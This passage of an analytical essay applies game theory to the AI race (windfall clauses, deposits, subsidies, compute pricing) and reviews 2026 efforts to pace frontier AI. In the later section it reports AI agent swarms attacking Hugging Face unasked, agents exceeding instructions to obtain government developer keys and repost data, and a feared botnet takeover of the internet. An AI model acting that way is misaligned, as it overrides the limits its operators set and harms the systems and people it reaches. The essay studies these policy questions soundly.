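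A benefits even though it will probably have to pay. Keeping 35% of a prize that it is sure to get safely, plus the good done by the rest, is worth more to it than a 40% chance of keeping everything. A would sign as long as *d* was at most 0.71. Bova and colleagues find that competitors usually gain more from a clause when the race is more dangerous.

A clause is less attractive to a team that already has a safe lead. If A were 1.2 ahead, it would take full precautions anyway, and the promise would only cost it money. Its refusal would do no harm in that race, but refusals may do harm in others, because every competitor is also tempted to stay out. A company that refused while its rivals signed would benefit from their donations and keep everything if it won.

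Bova and colleagues deal with this by making the clause take effect only if all the competitors sign. If a company refuses, the race continues as before, and that company gets no free share of its rivals' winnings. But this rule gives each competitor a veto. If each of five companies independently has a 90% chance of signing, the clause has only a 59% chance of taking effect. The companies might also have trouble deciding who counts as a competitor, especially if a foreign state runs one of the projects.

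The clause has to influence competitors before anyone has won, so its effect depends on what they believe the winner will do. If A and B think that any winner, including themselves, has only a 50% chance of paying, a promise of 65% has the same effect as a promise of 33%, and A's safety is 0.55 instead of 1. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. They show that companies would usually still want the clause once they knew who was ahead, but they don't show that the winner would still want it after winning. The promise is therefore most doubtful when the prize is large enough to give the winner power over the courts.

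*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calculates how much of the prize states would need to share. In the earlier example, where a disaster costs each state 200, a state deploys once the AI is worth more than 12.5. If the loser were guaranteed 44% of the value, neither would deploy until the AI was worth 112.5, where the two states together would break even. The required share rises with the size of the disaster, up to half. Tan also recommends prize-sharing alongside inspections, because a state that learns its rival is about to finish might otherwise rush out an unsafe system of its own.

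### Can a penalty deter someone who expects to be dead?

Liability addresses the third premise, that a disaster harms every competitor, whoever caused it. In Tan's comparison between deploying first and second, a loss shared equally cancels out, but a penalty on only the deploying state does not. In the same example, a state that had to pay 150 after a disaster would wait until its AI was worth 50 instead of 12.5. The penalty would have to be 400, twice each state's loss from the disaster, to delay deployment until it was worthwhile for both states together.

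The threat of a fine after a disaster can't deter a developer that expects the disaster to kill everyone, because nobody would be left to collect it. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit money before they deploy, either in escrow or through a catastrophe bond. A developer would lose the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong.

Tan's equations don't quite match this proposal, because they apply the penalty only when the AI is unsafe, and so they understate how well a deposit could work. Suppose a developer loses its deposit for any uncertified deployment but cares about the money only if it survives. The value at which it deploys is then 12.5 plus the deposit, so a deposit of 37.5, rather than 150, is enough to raise that value to 50. Such a penalty can deter even a developer that believes a disaster would kill everyone, because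 it would still care about losing the money if its AI turned out to be safe.

Tan also argues that penalties after smaller accidents would discourage the deadliest ones, because a developer can't tell in advance how bad a failure would be. The argument has some merit, but the penalty would have to be larger. If only one failure in four left anyone to pay and anyone to collect, it would take a penalty of 600 to deter the state in the example as much as a penalty of 150 collected after every failure.

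The deposit must also be large compared with the prize, and Tan acknowledges that a developer might willingly give it up for strategic dominance. The developer might even expect to take the money back once it dominated the world. Governments could impose deposits on companies but not on each other. Inspectors would also have to be able to tell safe systems from unsafe ones. If they wrongly certified a dangerous system, the developer would keep its deposit and have no further reason to hesitate.

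### Subsidies and the price of computing power

The first premise, that precautions slow teams down, may be the easiest for a government to change on its own. Suppose a subsidy paid for enough extra researchers and computing power to halve how much precautions slow teams in the 2013 model. B would then have to give up twice as much safety to overtake A, and A's safety would rise from 0.4 to 0.8.

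Making all computing power cheaper can raise the risk of disaster, because competitors can spend the savings on capability. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model competitors that divide their spending between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. When the competitors are alike, a higher price for computing power makes them safer only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. Under that condition, a lower price raises the risk.

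For example, suppose computing power gets cheaper and every competitor doubles the amount it uses for both capability and safety research. If the stronger systems are 60% more dangerous and the extra safety work removes 30% of the danger, the overall danger rises by 12%. If the safety work removes half, the danger falls by 20%. Cheaper computing power is therefore good or bad depending on whether safety research can make as much use of it as capability research can. Automated testing probably can, but safety work that depends on new ideas or human judgement may benefit much less.

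Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager also find that a large enough subsidy to a single competitor can make the risk of disaster arbitrarily small, because the favoured competitor gets so far ahead that it can be careful without losing its lead. When competitors differ in productivity, subsidising the more productive one is often better. But a government that did this would be choosing the winner, and a subsidy large enough to end the race would concentrate power as much as a merger would.

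### When a rule binds only one country

A government can impose deposits, subsidies and safety requirements on its own companies, but its rivals abroad will carry on. This is the fourth premise, that one competitor's restraint doesn't remove the danger. Gan tests several rules for a leading country whose follower keeps racing:

| Rule in the leading country | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if the danger lasts until both finish |
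|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly limit on risk | 97% | 99% |
| More computing power for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of computing power for capability, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |

A monthly limit on risk would make the leader's own AI safer but raise the risk to the world. It would slow the leader most near the end of the race, when its systems are strongest, and give the follower time to build equally powerful systems with less safety research behind them.

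Under the rule that takes computing power from customers, companies would use a quarter of their computing power for safety instead of a twentieth, and capability research would continue at full speed. They would lose revenue, which a government could replace, although Gan doesn't estimate what that would cost. This rule should appeal even to people who think the United States must not slow down. But it helps only in the first column, where the leader's victory makes the follower's AI harmless.

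The leader can also gain time by slowing the follower. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, roughly what limits on chip sales might do, lengthens its catch-up time by 1.3 months. Halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader adds 2.9 months. If the leader pauses for as long as it safely can, the risk in the first column falls from 29% to 24% with slower research growth and to 18% with slower copying. Companies could therefore make a pause safer by guarding their research, without waiting for a treaty.

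In the second column, the follower's own precautions matter most. If the follower did as much safety research as the leader does at full speed, the risk after the leader's 12-month pause would fall from 94% to 62%. If it instead kept its own programme and adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would fall to 47%, which is another reason for the leader to share what it learns.

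## What happened when companies and governments tried to slow down in 2026?

Between June and November 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies said publicly that AI development should slow down, and some asked the US government for help. What followed is evidence about two of the five premises: that one competitor's restraint does not remove the danger, and that no binding agreement to hold back is available.

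### Asking for the option to slow down

On June 4, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a post by Marina Favaro, the head of its research institute, and Jack Clark, a co-founder. They warned that AI might soon design and train its own successors, and reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. The company was then valued at almost $1 trillion and was preparing to go public (Fortune, 2026).

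Clark and Favaro wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*), but they did not promise that Anthropic would slow down. They proposed a mechanism that would let the leading developers check that rivals around the world had slowed or stopped. It would also have to stop a bad actor from using the slowdown to "jump ahead in secret" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

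They feared that without such a mechanism, the "least cautious" developers would catch up. *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a company that slowed down alone might even make the world less safe, which is a stronger claim than the fourth premise.

The post had critics on both sides. A writer for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, agreed with the warning but thought Anthropic had understated both the risks and the barriers to controlling them. The Internet Governance Project (2026) considered the post an old demand for a pause with more rational-looking arguments. It added that people who predicted the end of human jobs had yet to explain an American unemployment rate of 4.3%.

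In July, more than 1,000 employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included leaders of the competing companies, among them Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

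Leo Gao of OpenAI said that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would help create "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common knowledge can help in a trust dilemma, where each player is waiting for a sign that the others would pause too, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by racing even if its rival is certain to pause. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

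The government took a modest first step on August 4, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed at the White House to a voluntary framework that lets it review frontier models before release. Fortune (2026) reports that the administration doesn't plan to publish the framework, which annoyed smaller AI companies. Outsiders therefore can't see which models it covers. Reviewing a model before release also doesn't limit how fast a company trains its next one.

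### Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". According to Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026), Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Four days after the resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

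Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was OpenAI's July incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models, although nobody had asked them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

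Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026, he believed, an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models.
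2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with legal help from their governments.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with those that serve everybody, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for anyone else. Nolan reports that its evaluators can publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Amodei stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan is therefore closer to the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's second model than to the stop in their first.

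Amodei wants an extra year or two, but he also accepts a limit that would make it hard to get. If American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, he writes, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". Suppose the lead is three months, about the gap between the best public models, and American companies drop to half their present speed. If Chinese companies continue at full speed, they catch up after six months, and the slowdown has gained only three months for safety research. If Chinese companies slow to three-quarters of their present speed because they have less American work to copy, they catch up after a year, and the gain is six months. For a gain of a full year, they would have to slow to about 63%. Most of the extra year or two would therefore have to come from a deal with China or a longer American lead.

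Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and in an interview released that day he said OpenAI had too much safety work to do to go public in 2026. Hassabis thought the direction was correct but that "the details need working through". Altman also committed OpenAI to similar outside oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. But Berkowitz pointed out that the companies had yet to agree on what "slow" meant.

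### Why didn't they just stop?

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favor the companies they are meant to restrain.

The dare is only partly fair. A company that stops alone loses out in both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma, so refusing to do so doesn't prove that its fears are fake. But companies can take some precautions without a partner, as Anthropic did when it invited evaluators in. Altman conceded this when he said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin.

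In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf accepts that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that when Amodei wrote his essay, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares on the prospect of a $30 trillion market. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the share sale. He also disputes Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, because banks listen to their supervisors only when the government can impose serious penalties.

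Other critics suspected that the companies wanted protection from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". A joint slowdown would indeed suit whoever is ahead, because it would tend to keep the competitors in the same order. In the two-team example from the 2013 model, only the leader gained from an agreement on full safety.

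By that logic, Anthropic's rivals should have objected, but Altman and Musk agreed. They may have shared Amodei's fears, but they may also have hoped that the leader would slow down more than they did, or that expensive audits would burden smaller companies more than their own. Either fear of a disaster or a wish to protect their position could have led them to endorse the essay, so we can't tell from the endorsements which motive was stronger.

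### Is a joint slowdown illegal?

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that Amodei's essay and the replies to it on September 12 amounted to an illegal deal. If the companies develop AI more slowly than they would under competition, subscribers get less for their money.

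American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it doesn't stop them from reaching similar decisions separately. Three approving posts on social media look more like separate decisions, since they contained no terms to keep or break. A useful pact would carry more legal risk, because the exact limits, dates and mutual inspections that would help rivals trust each other would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an agreement.

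Amodei had foreseen the problem. He suggested that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", even if it took no part in them. The plaintiffs object to the companies settling the matter among themselves, not to such a waiver or to regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

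The court does not appear to have ruled on these claims by early December, and antitrust class actions often take years. In the meantime, the suit gives every company's lawyers a reason to advise against detailed talks with rivals.

### Washington and Beijing

The day after the essay appeared, Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising fears about "things that won't happen". He wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI wins".

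TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Beijing also dismissed the calls for a slowdown, calling them "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

Chinese officials had reasons to be suspicious. Amodei's essay described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world. In May, Anthropic had argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. By June, a summary of Anthropic's pause proposal by Fudan University in Shanghai had already emphasised the proposal's "strict limitations". If America slowed down only as far as its lead allowed and kept restricting chip exports, China would be safer but still behind. China might gain from that plan if it feared a disaster enough, but it would have little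 reason to see it as equal restraint. Bauschard, who agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

Later in September, Xi visited Washington for a three-day summit. The two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, and the White House said both sides would use it.) CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

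The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if one country's agents broke into the other's computers by accident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. The channel is also a poor basis for a pause. To trust the other's restraint, each country would need to know what the other was training, and a message sent after an incident reveals little about that.

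After the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

### A "morally binding" promise

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing". These include checks by outside evaluators and oversight by an independent board. Trump compared the accord to a constitution and called it "morally binding".

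The accord relies on the companies to police themselves, and Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing". It is only a moral obligation, so a company that ignored it might suffer some embarrassment but would not be fined. A penalty ends a prisoner's dilemma only if it outweighs what a player gains by racing, and embarrassment probably does not when the prize may be trillions of dollars.

The companies also did not promise to slow down. Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Sacks treated the accord as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". He had some grounds for calling it that, because the accord spread his idea of outside evaluators to companies that had not adopted it, and its mention of future "laws or regulations" leaves room for penalties later.

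### Did anyone slow down?

OpenAI slowed down, at least for a time. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after the July incident. In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models. Over the summer, its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites. Some had found developer keys for Department of Education data, and others had copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again.

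These pauses contradict Gao's comment that nobody is willing to stop alone, but not the fourth premise, because the rest of the industry carried on. OpenAI also kept selling AI, and days after announcing the second pause it presented a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a new personal assistant. A pause in training affects releases only months later, so the launches that autumn don't show that the pause was fake. To measure the slowdown, outsiders would need to know how long it lasted and how much computing power stood idle or went to safety research.

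Amodei writes that Anthropic delayed its main training run by six weeks and had begun working with embedded evaluators by late November. But it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 that month, and METR estimates that its progress had already doubled in speed. At that speed, a company that loses six weeks in a year makes slightly less progress than it would have without the delay, but still about 1.8 times as much as it used to.

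Musk and Hassabis didn't announce any delay when they endorsed the essay. The industry as a whole doesn't appear to have slowed by December, although a few months is a short time to judge.

No binding agreement existed by then either, but the reasons differ between companies and countries. In principle, Congress could have imposed a binding rule on American companies all along. Industries usually resist regulation, but some of these companies' leaders asked for it, and the president refused. In his November essay, Amodei proposes a law that would make companies assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also control the pace of frontier development and set speed limits to keep AI from completely taking over its own development. If a later Congress passed such a law, the fifth premise would be false for the American companies. *What Would Need to Happen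 to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes another obstacle, which is that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI.

The premise held up better between the United States and China. The White House had said the new dialogue would next meet by November, but it is unclear whether it did. Trump and Xi were still far apart when they held talks in Shenzhen that month. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Xi's position sounds more favourable to an agreement, but a country that is behind has an interest in rules that restrain the country ahead. Keeping AI under human control is also a much vaguer aim than slowing down, which Beijing had rejected when the American companies called for it.

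### Which game were they playing?

Competitors would call for a joint slowdown in either game, because each does better when both pause than when both race, by one point in the prisoner's dilemma and two in the trust dilemma. In both games, a player also gains when its rival pauses, whether or not it pauses itself. So even a company that meant to keep racing would have had a reason to praise Amodei's essay.

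Suppose a company in a trust dilemma had a 90% chance of endorsing the essay, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma had an 80% chance. After seeing an endorsement, someone who thought the two games equally likely should raise the probability of a trust dilemma only from 50% to 53%.

Watching a company that knows its rivals have slowed down would be far more informative. The company would stay slow too in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would speed up unless it feared a penalty. If the chance that it stays slow is 80% in a trust dilemma and 10% in a prisoner's dilemma, seeing it stay slow would raise the probability of a trust dilemma from 50% to 89%. No company was in that position in 2026, because the leading developers never all slowed down at the same time with someone checking that they had.

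OpenAI's pauses came closest to testing whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. Its rivals would have used the pauses to get ahead in a prisoner's dilemma, while in a trust dilemma they would have slowed down too, but only if they expected OpenAI to stay stopped. Because OpenAI always intended to resume, the fact that its rivals carried on is consistent with both. Anthropic's later delay doesn't settle the question either, because its stated reasons were security and alignment.

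The help that companies ask for is also a clue to which game they think they are in. Proof that rivals are slowing down can be enough in a trust dilemma, whereas a prisoner's dilemma requires penalties. In June, Clark and Favaro asked mainly for a way to check on rivals. By November, Amodei wanted legislation. He may have come to see the game as a prisoner's dilemma, but a company in a trust dilemma would also want a law if it thought even one rival would race regardless.

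Anthropic's invitation to evaluators is weak evidence of a trust dilemma, because a company that planned to cheat on a pact would have reason to keep out people who might catch it. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had not removed so much from METR's published assessment of Anthropic's speed.

Trump's statements don't fit either game. Someone who thinks that the disaster won't happen, and that America is winning, may prefer a race to a joint pause. Game theorists call this deadlock. If a player values racing alone at 4, both sides racing at 3, both pausing at 2 and pausing alone at 1, racing is the dominant strategy, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but the player is content with the resulting race. Inspections wouldn't persuade such a player to pause, because it doesn't want a joint pause. It would have to change its mind about the danger or the prize. One way to test whether Trump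 is in this position would be to offer him a verified pause that preserved the American lead. If he refused, distrust of China would not be the main obstacle.

Embedded evaluators could supply some of the missing evidence about the companies. If evaluators at several rivals recorded how much computing power went into training each week, their records could show what the others did when one company paused. OpenAI already expects to need another pause, and the records would be most useful if they began before then.
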